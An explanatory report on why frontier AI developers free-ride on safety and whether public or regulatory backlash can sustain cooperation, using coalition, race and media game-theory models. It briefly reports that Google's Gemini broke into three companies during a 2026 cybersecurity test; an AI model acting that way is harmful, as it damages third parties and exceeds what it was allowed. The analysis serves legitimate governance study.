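# Free-riding on safety among AI developers: how public and regulatory backlash affects cooperation

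## What free-riding on AI safety means and what would show that backlash works

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, which the industry calls frontier models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini; Meta, xAI and several Chinese firms compete with them. Any of these companies can make its systems safer by testing for longer, holding a model back, or moving researchers from capability work to safety work. That company pays for the extra safety alone, but much of the benefit goes to everybody, including its rivals, so each company has a reason to leave the safety effort to the others. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, published an early analysis of this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019).

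Restraint is a developer's choice to give up money, staff, computing power, or sales, or to release later, for the sake of safety. Free-riding means benefiting from other developers' restraint without practising it. Backlash is a damaging reaction to a developer's conduct, whether from the public (customers, staff, media, investors) or from public authorities. Under partial cooperation, where only some developers practise restraint, backlash could make free-riding unprofitable, or it could also hurt the careful developers and give them a reason to stop being careful.

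### Safety costs and who gets the benefits

In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model, the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, which Amodei considers significant because only a few months often separate the leading US companies, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to projects such as alignment, the work of getting a system to act as people intend. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of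 GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI forgoes revenue from the model while it is held back.

The cost of safety precautions is hard to estimate, but the prospectus Anthropic wrote for investors before listing its shares in November provides some evidence. More than 80 percent of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports. Anthropic also conceded that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept no such limits. If sales depend that heavily on new models, a delay matters, though some of the revenue presumably arrives later and is not lost. The concession itself is weak evidence of a large cost, because companies list even remote risks in a prospectus.

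Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others (it is non-rival) and nobody can be kept from using it (it is non-excludable). Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply the idea to AI safety and make the standard prediction that developers will provide too little of it, because each bears the costs of its own safety work but shares the benefits with everyone else. The philosopher Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, gives the textbook example of a city subway that every resident wants but would rather not pay for. He treats AI itself as the public good. That seems a stretch, since AI companies exclude people who don't pay, and safety fits the definition better.

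The clearest shared benefit is a lower risk of accidents. A large AI accident would injure people who never bought the product, and any developer's restraint lowers that risk for all of them. But NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned investors that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar measures, which would leave risks that its own approach cannot fully remove. Lighter regulation is also a shared benefit, because if careful developers prevent scandals that would lead legislators to tighten the rules, careless developers enjoy the same lenient rules. Public trust is only partly shared. It rises and falls for the whole industry unless people can tell developers apart, in which case each company keeps the benefit of its own good reputation.

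Other benefits of safety are private from the start. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He says those rivals then take an interest in the practice "almost without fail", and that something similar happens at times with customers and the media. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This is an executive's description of his own company's strategy, and he gives no figures. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whether or not those practices swayed them. The mechanism still matters here because a developer whose private gains exceed what it gives up for safety will practise restraint whatever its rivals do, without anyone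 having to punish those who don't.

Safety research can be a public or a private good. Once a developer publishes a method, all its competitors can copy it. Blomquist and colleagues note that the computing power and specialists behind the method are rival and excludable. Some safety techniques also make a system more capable, which gives their owner a reason to keep them secret.

### Conduct that only resembles free-riding

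A holdout is a developer that does not join a safety commitment, for whatever reason. Some holdouts free-ride, meaning they leave to others safety work that they believe someone should do. Others honestly think the danger is small. Outsiders will struggle to tell the difference. Askell and colleagues observe that even people who know a system's technical details find its safety hard to measure, so there may be little agreement on whether a given system is dangerous. For example, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the people who ran the safety tests on OpenAI's model Astra told the company they could not tell whether it was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez attributes the release to competition, but OpenAI may instead have read the same inconclusive tests more optimistically. Its private estimate of the risk would show which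 explanation is right, but outsiders seldom see such estimates.

Some holdouts cannot afford the measure. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council on science and technology, who objects that the rules Amodei proposes are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but the many makers of small custom models cannot. Sacks opposes the rules, which he calls regulatory capture, but an audit does cost a start-up a far larger share of its revenue than it costs Anthropic. A company that spends billions on computing power cannot use this excuse. The risk also remains when a small developer cannot afford the measure, since safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

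Breaking a promise is also different from free-riding. Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to hosting independent evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI followed. By December thezvi judged that both were doing useful things but that neither was granting the full access it had promised. If he is right, both companies broke a promise but still take on a safety burden that others avoid. A developer that makes no promises can also free-ride for years without breaking any.

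What backlash can achieve depends on why a developer holds back on safety. New evidence might persuade one that doubts the risk, and money or a simpler rule might help a small one. Punishment suits a developer that expects the danger and has the means to address it but leaves that to others. If critics punish the other kinds, they may get only a public statement that takes little effort and doesn't change the risk.

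### Why ordinary incentives may be too weak

Car makers and drug companies also compete, but most of them do not keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other. Askell and colleagues attribute this to pressures in established industries, where customers avoid unsafe products, courts award damages and regulators impose penalties. They doubt that these pressures are as strong for AI developers.

Customers can reward safety only if they can see it, and they cannot inspect a complex model any more than passengers can inspect aviation software. Waiting for failures to show which products are unsafe works badly when one failure might be irreversible. Developers may also be overconfident about their own systems.

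Liability works poorly when harm is very large, very diffuse, or falls on future generations, who cannot sue. A court can hardly trace a general loss of trust in online sources to one company. The damages from a catastrophe could exceed what any developer or insurer can pay, so a developer that thinks only of its own losses will treat every disaster beyond that limit as equally bad.

AI is hard to regulate because regulators need detailed knowledge of a fast-moving technology and companies can move to another country. Little regulation was aimed at AI in 2019. Some has arrived since, such as California's SB 53, but regulators still have trouble getting the knowledge they need.

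All three forces weaken further if progress comes in a sudden leap, because the company that makes the leap may gain a decisive lead before customers, courts or officials can respond. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their argument is speculative. They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they admit that companies which enter a market late often do better. Anthropic's figures show that new models sell, yet Yeni Şafak also reports that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the market lead for long. This looks like what Askell and colleagues call a perpetual race, in which companies keep competing to stay ahead and none of them finally wins.

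### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues reduce the problem to two developers, each of which either cooperates (develops responsibly) or defects. They can still compete on everything else. Let *a* be a developer's payoff when both cooperate, *b* its payoff when it cooperates alone, *c* its payoff when it defects against a cooperator, and *d* its payoff when both defect. If it puts the chance that its rival cooperates at *p*, then cooperating is rational when

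*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

The left side is what it expects from cooperating and the right side is what it expects from defecting. Each of the five factors moves one term:

- High trust raises *p*. Evaluators inside every lab could confirm that rivals run the safety tests they claim to run.
- Shared upside raises *a*. If developers agree early on good tests for dangerous abilities, they all suffer fewer failures and less misuse.
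- Low exposure raises *b*. A lab that delays a release loses less ground if its pursuers need that release in order to keep up.
- Low advantage lowers *c*. Where the law demands a safety test before release, a developer cannot win customers by skipping it.
- Shared downside lowers *d*. If careless developers cause a disaster, customers may abandon AI products from every company.

Low exposure is the least intuitive of these. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* illustrates a version of it, estimating that Chinese labs trail American ones by six to seven months and would trail by 13 to 14 if they could not learn from American models and methods. So if US labs held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. The estimate concerns distant followers and delayed releases,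 so it is less reassuring for a lab whose nearest rival is eight weeks behind and develops its own methods.

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain summary of the paper, illustrates shared downside with the nuclear power industry, which created and funded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the Three Mile Island accident.

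Trust matters less than its place at the top of the list suggests. With invented payoffs of *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, defecting pays one unit more whatever the rival does, so the inequality fails at every value of *p*. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied that label to the 2026 calls for a joint slowdown. Trust starts to matter only after something has changed the payoffs. Even then, it can do harm by encouraging free-riding. In games where each side does best by doing the opposite of the other, a developer that feels sure its rival will take care has less reason to take care itself, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge in a note.

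The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out a lot. Real cooperation is a matter of degree. A developer may defect unintentionally because it fails to foresee the consequences of spending too little on safety. Agreements can be so vague that nobody can tell whether a company has kept them. Real developers also interact repeatedly, so they can build trust early and retaliate later, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round. However, they may not be free to put an agreement in writing. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that US antitrust law may treat a joint promise of pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up) as a pact between competitors to restrict output.

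### Individual and collective sanctions

Backlash changes the payoffs in this game, and it matters a great deal which developers it penalises. An individual sanction falls only on the developer that provoked it, as when a regulator fines one company for skipping a test. A collective sanction falls on the whole industry, including developers that practised restraint, as when a government freezes all frontier training after one company's accident.

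The invented payoffs above show how individual and collective sanctions differ. Suppose a developer loses 1.5 only if it defects itself. Defecting now yields 2.5 against a cooperator and −0.5 against another defector, while cooperating still yields 3 and 0. Cooperating is better in both cases, so the developer need not trust its rival. Now suppose instead that both developers lose 1.5 whenever either defects. Cooperating is still better against a cooperator (3 versus 2.5), but it is worse against a defector (−1.5 versus −0.5). A developer will cooperate only if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is above two-thirds, and if the rival then defects, the developer is penalized for the rival's choice.

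A general rule is not necessarily a collective sanction in this sense. A law that makes every developer run the same test costs them all money, but it also protects those who would have run it anyway, because their competitors can no longer skip it.

### The five links between backlash and continued cooperation

For backlash to keep cooperation going, five things have to happen:

1. Someone notices the free-riding.
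2. Someone reacts.
3. The reaction costs the free-rider more than the safety cost it saved.
4. The free-rider changes course.
5. The cooperators stay.

No single study covers the whole chain, so each piece of evidence applies only to the link it tests. A survey in which people say they would drop an unsafe product helps show whether someone reacts, but not whether the lost sales would outweigh the savings or what the developer would do next.

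Free-riding on safety is hard to notice. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Skipped tests are even harder to notice because, unlike such an incident, they leave no victims or traces. Mandatory risk reports would help, although thezvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement that an unwilling developer would find hard to game.

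People who react to a developer's free-riding also give something up. A customer who leaves loses a product she likes, and an employee who resigns loses a salary, while the benefit of disciplining the developer spreads to everyone. Each may therefore leave it to others to detect or punish free-riders, which is called second-order free-riding.

Whether backlash deters a developer depends on both the size of the punishment and the chance of receiving it. A developer that saves $1 billion by skipping a safety measure, and expects a one-in-four chance of being caught and punished, will come out ahead on average unless the punishment is at least $4 billion. Even a punishment that large may not change the developer's conduct, because the developer can hide the conduct better, move abroad or treat the penalty as a cost of business.

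People most easily forget to ask whether the cooperators will keep cooperating. Many developers practise conditional cooperation, which means they cooperate only as long as enough others do. Rodriguez recounts that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company would not pace its development alone, though the delay it announced in November was unilateral. Theorists ask when such a group forms a stable coalition, one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In practice, it is hard to know when too few others are cooperating. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause by a single lab that ends if the others do not follow, but concedes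 that the lab would have to decide on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour, which companies tend not to act on. Such a lab may end its pause when its rivals were about to slow down, or keep waiting for rivals that never will.

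## Formal models of how many developers cooperate when others free-ride

Economists first worked out how many participants will cooperate when others free-ride by studying cartels, which are groups of firms that agree to produce less so that the price rises. Sellers outside the cartel also get the higher price, without limiting their own output. AI developers that practise restraint are in a similar position to the cartel's members, except that the benefit they provide to everyone is a lower risk of disaster.

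### Why some coalitions hold together

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, consider an industry of identical firms. Some of them form a cartel and set the price, and the rest sell as much as they want at that price. Members earn more as the cartel grows, but outsiders always earn more than members, because they get the same price without holding back output. The economist George Stigler had noticed the same thing about mergers. The promoter of a merger, he wrote, gets from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

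This might suggest that every member should leave. But a firm that leaves also makes the cartel smaller, which lowers the price it will get as an outsider. Let *M*(*k*) be what each member earns when the cartel has *k* members, and *O*(*k*) what each outsider earns. The cartel is then

- internally stable if *O*(*k* − 1) ≤ *M*(*k*), so that no member gains by leaving, and
- externally stable if *M*(*k* + 1) ≤ *O*(*k*), so that no outsider gains by joining.

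A stable coalition meets both conditions. d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that one always exists when the number of firms is finite. Their proof starts with a cartel of one and adds a firm whenever an outsider would gain by joining. Each enlarged cartel is internally stable, because the newcomer has just gained by joining and all firms are identical. The process stops when no outsider would gain by joining or no outsiders remain.

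The proof doesn't show how large the stable cartel is. In d'Aspremont and colleagues' worked example, it has three members in any industry of four or more firms, so it has little effect in a large industry. With infinitely many tiny firms, no cartel is stable, because one firm's departure doesn't change the price. Frontier AI has few developers, which helps cooperation because each can see that its own departure would make a difference.

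Environmental treaties raise the same problem, because no third party can enforce them. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concluded that such treaties can improve little on having no agreement when many countries share the resource. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews the models that followed. In these models, typically only two or three countries join without extra incentives. Under a common assumption about the shape of costs and benefits, at most four join, however many countries there are.

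### An example with six developers

Suppose there are six identical developers. A developer that exercises restraint gives up 10 and provides every developer, itself included, a benefit of 4. No developer would do this alone, since it would give up 10 to get 4. Developers that join a coalition all exercise restraint, but only if this leaves them jointly better off than if none of them did. A coalition of two would not exercise restraint, because each member would give up 10 to get 8, but a coalition of three would, because each member would get 12.

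| Developers in the coalition | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 (inactive) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 14 | none left |

The only stable active coalition has three members. If one leaves, the other two stop cooperating and the leaver's payoff falls from 2 to 0. If an outsider joins, its payoff falls from 12 to 6. A coalition of four is unstable because a member can raise its payoff from 6 to 12 by leaving, while the other three keep cooperating. Having no coalition is also stable, but only because a single developer that signs up changes nothing. With three cooperators, the six developers earn 42 in total, half of the 84 they would earn if all cooperated.

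The three stay together only because each believes the other two would give up if it left. If the other two would carry on for a while, a member could leave and collect 8 instead of 2 in the meantime. So a careful developer that announces it will practise restraint whatever happens may give its partners a reason to leave.

Lowering the cost of restraint can reduce the number of developers who cooperate. If the cost falls from 10 to 7, two developers are enough to gain jointly, so the third has no reason to stay in the coalition. The benefit that restraint brings to each developer then drops from 12 to 8. This odd result depends on the coalition rule, but it shows that the number of cooperators is a poor measure of how attractive cooperation is.

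### Adding a sanction on free-riders

Now suppose there is an individual sanction, under which each free-rider, but no cooperator, loses an amount *r* whenever a coalition is active. An outsider facing a coalition of three gets 12 − *r* if it stays out and 6 if it joins, so it joins only if *r* is more than 6. The next outsider compares 16 − *r* with 10, and the last compares 20 − *r* with 14. The threshold is 6 each time because a developer that free-rides avoids losing 10 but gives up the 4 that its own restraint would have brought it.

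A sanction below 6 changes nobody's choice. A sanction of 5, for example, lowers the three free-riders' combined payoff by 15 without improving safety. If the sanction is above 6, all six developers cooperate, so none is sanctioned. Real developers have different costs, so a rising sanction would probably lead them to cooperate one at a time. A private reward for restraint, such as better recruits, works the same way once it is worth more than 6.

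The sanction's timing also matters. Suppose free-riders lose 3 even when no coalition exists. Two developers that act together now get −2 each, which is better than the −3 they would get by doing nothing, so they will act without a third. The third member would rather leave and get 8 − 3 = 5 than stay and get 2, so the stable coalition shrinks from three to two. A moderate sanction on all careless developers can reduce cooperation because it removes the threat that the coalition will collapse if one member leaves.

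Another possibility is to penalise only developers that leave an agreement. Grabisch and colleagues show in an example that a cost of leaving can enlarge the stable coalition. In the six-developer case, an exit cost above 6 would stop members from leaving any active coalition, but it would give outsiders no reason to join. Backlash against broken promises works like this exit cost, since it doesn't affect a developer that never promised anything.

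None of this explains who would impose a sanction large enough to work. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, for instance by restricting trade, but that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. Cutting off a leading AI developer may have the same problems.

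### What happens when the assumptions change

In the example, each developer's restraint is worth 4 to every developer, whatever the others do. Disaster risk may not add up this way, because one careless developer could be enough to cause a disaster. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. In the extreme case, nobody benefits unless all six developers practise restraint, and then each gives up 10 to gain 24. Nobody can free-ride, because the benefit disappears if any developer drops out. Full cooperation is stable without any sanction, but so is no cooperation, and a single holdout that thinks the danger is imaginary can prevent everyone from benefiting. The sanction above wouldn't apply to that holdout, because it requires an active coalition and the other five developers would never form one.

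In a milder and perhaps more realistic version, each careless developer independently causes a disaster with probability 20 percent. With six careless developers, the chance of avoiding disaster is about 26 percent, and it rises to 33 percent if one of them becomes careful. When only one careless developer is left, its restraint raises the chance from 80 to 100 percent. A developer's restraint therefore achieves more when more of the others are already careful, which favours conditional cooperation but makes it hard to start.

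Holdouts may also speed up when others slow down. If this cancels half of the benefit, a coalition of five only breaks even, so again all six developers cooperate or none does. It is not obvious that holdouts would speed up, because that depends on what they are competing for.

Developers also differ in size, and one that accounts for a large part of the risk might gain enough from its own restraint to act alone. But a large coalition of unequal members can achieve little. Grabisch and colleagues report that Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2013) found that large treaties were stable only when they included countries that gain a lot from polluting and suffer little from it. Those countries add little to the joint effort, so emissions hardly fall. The equivalent in AI would be a safety pledge with many signatories in which the newest members promise very little.

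Differences in capability also affect cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states of unequal strength that each either pause or race towards superintelligence. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause. If both care more about losing to the rival, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly equal in strength. Between these extremes, a mutual pause can be stable if each trusts the other. In another case, the stronger state pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the weaker one races because it sees a small chance to overtake. The paper is a preprint about governments, but the last case would fit a cautious market leader with a desperate competitor.

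Repetition ought to help, because developers can punish a free-rider later. Suppose the six developers play repeatedly and agree to abandon all restraint forever if anyone cheats. A cheater gets 20 once and then nothing, while a cooperator gets 14 every round. Cooperating is the better choice as long as developers value the next round at least 30 percent as much as the present one, which is not very demanding. But the punishment also hurts the developers who impose it. After one developer cheats, the other five could still earn 10 each by continuing to cooperate, so they would be tempted to forgive, and the cheater would keep collecting 20. Barrett therefore also examined repeated agreements whose punishments the parties would not want to renegotiate, and his pessimistic result for large groups still held.

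A punishment would be more credible if it did less harm to the labs imposing it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an intermediary that arranges deals between labs to share data and computing power. The intermediary charges a fee to fund alignment research and excludes any lab that avoids paying. The other labs lose one trading partner but don't have to abandon safety. The scheme has not been put into practice, and it requires labs to want such deals.

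### The first models of an AI race

The coalition models leave out competition to be first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) centres on this competition and became the starting point for later models of AI races. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures enmity between the teams.

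If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, then in equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice alone, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. With *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 percent for five.

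In this model, only the winner's safety level matters, so a team that loses because it took great care has protected nobody. This makes partial cooperation look worse than it does in the treaty models, where each cooperator contributes something. The result follows from the assumption that one AI decides everything, which is less plausible if several developers release powerful systems within months of each other.

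More knowledge about capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, the risk rises from 50 to about 67 percent, whether each team knows only its own capability or all capabilities are public. A team that knows its rival is close behind knows that cutting corners could decide the race. But the teams in the model choose only once, so they can't use this information to respond to a rival that cheats.

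### Pacing between two firms that watch each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let firms respond. Two firms continuously choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Safety knowledge and institutions improve at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, which sets a safety threshold for AI capability. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a risk of disaster that stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

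A firm's profit rises with its own progress at rate *α* and falls with its rival's progress at the smaller rate *β*. Development costs nothing, so the only reason to slow down is the risk of losing future profits. Any concern for the rest of humanity would make cooperation easier than the model predicts.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile both firms always go at full speed. The pacing profile works as follows:

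- A firm that is behind races until it has caught up.
- A firm that is ahead may race a little further, then pauses or moves at the speed of safety while the other catches up.
- Firms that are level race while they are below the safety threshold and then advance together at speed *g*.
- If level firms find themselves slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race.

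Because of the last rule, firms have to start pacing before capabilities get too far ahead of safety. After that point, they would lose too much growth by waiting and face too much danger in the meantime, so they would rather keep racing.

Whether firms can keep racing or pacing depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, a single measure of how dangerous it is to race from the threshold. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the effective hazard is below this amount, firms that start level at the threshold cannot keep pacing, because each does better by racing, whatever the other does. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up a larger amount of growth, (1 − *g*)*α*. When the hazard is above this larger amount, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while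 even against a rival that never does. Between the two amounts, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

The middle range matters most for backlash because expectations decide the outcome there. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, it runs from 0.5 to 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is level with the safety threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival will pace once it has caught up, slowing down leads to permanent safety. If the rival will never slow down, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of current profit by slowing until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 by racing at once. The leader therefore races, but it earns only about 1.5 percent more by doing so, and a small reward for slowing down would change its choice in this case.

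Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. Firms can also enforce pacing by threatening to race. Both pace until one departs from the plan, and then both race forever. As long as the risk stays low enough for this to be credible, the threat works exactly when firms would rather pace forever than race forever.

In a 2025 model by Tan, which Kapelko summarises, the size of the disaster has no effect on when a firm moves to get ahead of its rival, because the firm suffers the same loss whether it leads or follows. Firms can therefore race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that slows down lowers the risk, at least until its rival overtakes it. So a developer's response to danger depends on whether it thinks its own restraint would prevent the disaster or merely let someone else cause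 it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms agree on the risk, but a developer that believes the hazard is low would race even if its more worried rival offered to slow down.

Pacing becomes harder when firms can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a model becomes visible, and starts to earn profits and cause risk, only after a lag *L*. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lasting lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can react. Pacing fails at low hazard however short the lag, and survives any lag at high hazard. At intermediate hazards, it survives only up to a maximum lag, which can be very short. With the values above, their formula gives a maximum of about 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9 and about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6.

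Evaluators inside the labs could shorten the lag by revealing internal progress before release. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model cannot respond to a rival's move. Real developers can respond, but redirecting a large training programme takes time, so seeing a rival's progress early helps only if it leaves enough time to react.

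### How strong the incentive to race might be

Fudenberg and Koh show when racing is possible but don't estimate how much it speeds up development. Gan (2026) attempts that estimate for three labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power goes to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If no catastrophe happens, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it.

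In Gan's main scenario, racing labs get through this period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 6 percent. Under that rule, labs would put only 0.06 percent of computing power into capability research, which is close to a pause. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

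To explain the gap, Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard before a lab accepts it. For *N* labs the answer is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs this comes to about 8.3 percent a month, made up of three parts:

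- Discounting accounts for 0.25 points, because labs prefer earlier profits. A common rule would count only this part.
- The hazard externality accounts for 0.5 points, because each lab weighs its own loss from the added danger and ignores what the other two would lose.
- The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points.

The contest's dominance is less certain than it appears from these numbers. Gan chose *κ* rather than measuring it. He assumed that racing labs devote half their computing power to research and picked the *κ* that would make them do so, so the contest is credited with whatever the other two forces cannot explain. The contest's share of the gap in catastrophe risk also depends on which force he removes first. It is 91 percent if he removes the contest first and 39 percent if he removes the hazard externality first, for an average of 65 percent.

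The results also depend on how dangerous AI is assumed to be. The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At 25 percent, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. Below about 11.8 percent, the calculation breaks down because discounting and the hazard externality alone would make labs exceed the assumed speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although, unlike his scenario, the surveys do not assume a full-speed race. The finding that competing labs go faster than they would choose to go together is much more reliable than any of the percentages.

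One lab's restraint achieves some of what a common rule would. If one of the three labs slows to the 0.06 percent share, the other two slow from 50 to 35 percent instead of speeding up, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the same rule would bring if it bound all three. The other two slow down here because, with one fewer serious competitor, their odds are already better and another month's lead adds less.

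Gan shows that when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each lab keeps without winning, where *N* is the number of labs. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. The threshold is 3 times that value for three labs and 8 times for four, so with more labs, it takes a bigger prize for rivals to follow a small slowdown.

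The model leaves out the revenue that labs earn from customers along the way, so customers play almost no part in it. But backlash could still matter by reducing the prize for arriving first. Gan calculates that if a head start improved the odds half as much, racing labs would cut research from 50 to 8 percent of computing power and the risk would fall to 49 percent. Customers might have a similar effect if enough of them refused to reward a lab for arriving first. They would have to refuse when the most capable product was on offer, which is presumably when it would be hardest.

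Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. He concludes that it will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and leaves each lab's gain from going faster unchanged. Audits could still reduce risk by getting labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. It would fall further, but the labs would respond to the added safety by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. With a 25 percent safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4 percent.

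This verdict depends on Gan's assumption, which Fudenberg and Koh don't make, that each lab picks one research share for the whole period. No lab can then slow down on condition that the others do, or speed up to punish one that cheats. A voluntary promise to go slowly therefore cannot hold in Gan's model, while in Fudenberg and Koh's the threat of a renewed race can sustain it. Audits could support such a promise if they showed each lab what its rivals had built internally, but the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

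## Formal models of punishment by users and the media

The six-developer example included a sanction *r* on free-riders but left open who would impose it. Customers could do so by refusing products from careless developers, but they would first have to spend time or money finding out which developers are careless. Three papers by overlapping teams study this problem with evolutionary game theory, in which people gradually copy those who are doing well instead of calculating the best strategy.

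### How media coverage can make safety pay

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, model a population of developers and a population of users. A developer makes either a safe product or an unsafe one, and safety costs extra. It earns the same from every user who adopts its product, whereas the user gains from a safe product and loses from an unsafe one. Each user has one of four strategies:

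- Adopt every product.
- Refuse every product.
- Follow a good media outlet, which investigates developers and judges them correctly with probability *q*, but costs the user something.
- Follow a bad outlet, which is free and no more accurate than a coin flip.

The table gives the average payoffs, using numbers from one of the simulations multiplied by ten. The developer gains 4 from adoption, and safety costs it 1. The user gains 4 from a safe product and loses 8 from an unsafe one. The good outlet costs 0.5 and is right 90 percent of the time.

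| User's strategy | User's payoff, safe product | User's payoff, unsafe product | Developer's payoff, safe product | Developer's payoff, unsafe product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt everything | 4 | −8 | 3 | 4 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Follow the bad outlet | 2 | −4 | 1 | 2 |
| Follow the good outlet | 3.1 | −1.3 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

A developer earns more by being safe only when it meets a user who follows the good outlet. With any other user, even one who refuses all AI products, it earns 1 more by being unsafe. A total boycott therefore gives developers no reason to be safe.

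If all users follow the good outlet, a safe developer earns *q* times the benefit of adoption, minus the cost of safety. An unsafe developer earns (1 − *q*) times the benefit, because the outlet sometimes recommends it by mistake. Safety therefore pays when

(2*q* − 1) × benefit of adoption > cost of safety.

With a benefit of 4 and a safety cost of 1, *q* must exceed 0.625. With a safety cost of 2, *q* must exceed 0.75, and with a cost of 4 or more, even perfect coverage is not enough.

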